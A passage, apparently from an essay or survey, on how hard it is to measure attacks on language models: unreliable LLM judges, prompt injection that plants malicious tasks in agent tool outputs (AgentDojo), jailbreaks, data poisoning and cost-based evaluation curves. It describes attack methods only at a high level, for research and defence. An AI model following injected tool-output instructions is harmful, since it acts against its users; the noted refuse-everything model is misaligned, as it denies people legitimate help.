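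Researchers often can't tell for certain whether an attack on a language model has succeeded, because harm has no formal definition. They commonly use another language model to judge the answers, and many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. Human judges without expert knowledge may also be unable to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. A defence can score well just because it filters answers in the same way as the judge and therefore misses the same harmful ones. A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect safety score by this measure, though it is useless.

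Rando and colleagues include prompt injection among the problems where success is hard to define. That seems right for an attack that makes a summary slightly misleading. It is less convincing when the attacker wants an agent to do something specific, such as forward an e-mail, because a researcher can check whether the agent did it, much as one can run a rewritten intrusion to see whether it still works. AgentDojo, a test that NIST lists, plants malicious tasks in the data that an agent's tools return and checks whether the agent carries them out.

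The strongest attacks are also harder to find against language models than against image classifiers, for which automated gradient-based searches consistently found the worst cases. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot improve a prompt in tiny steps. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do, so a failed automated search is weak evidence of safety. NIST similarly warns that tests may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, more resources or better luck could exploit.

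One response would be to bring back the security evaluation curve of 2013, with hours of expert work, queries or dollars on the horizontal axis instead of distance. Souly and colleagues' comparison of 100, 250 and 500 documents is a short curve of this kind. For jailbreaks, hours would be hard to interpret, because the first person to find a working prompt may need days, while anyone who reads it online can copy it in a minute. The results may also go out of date, because companies often update their models without announcing it, and an attack that took an expert ten hours to find might fail or become easier a week later.
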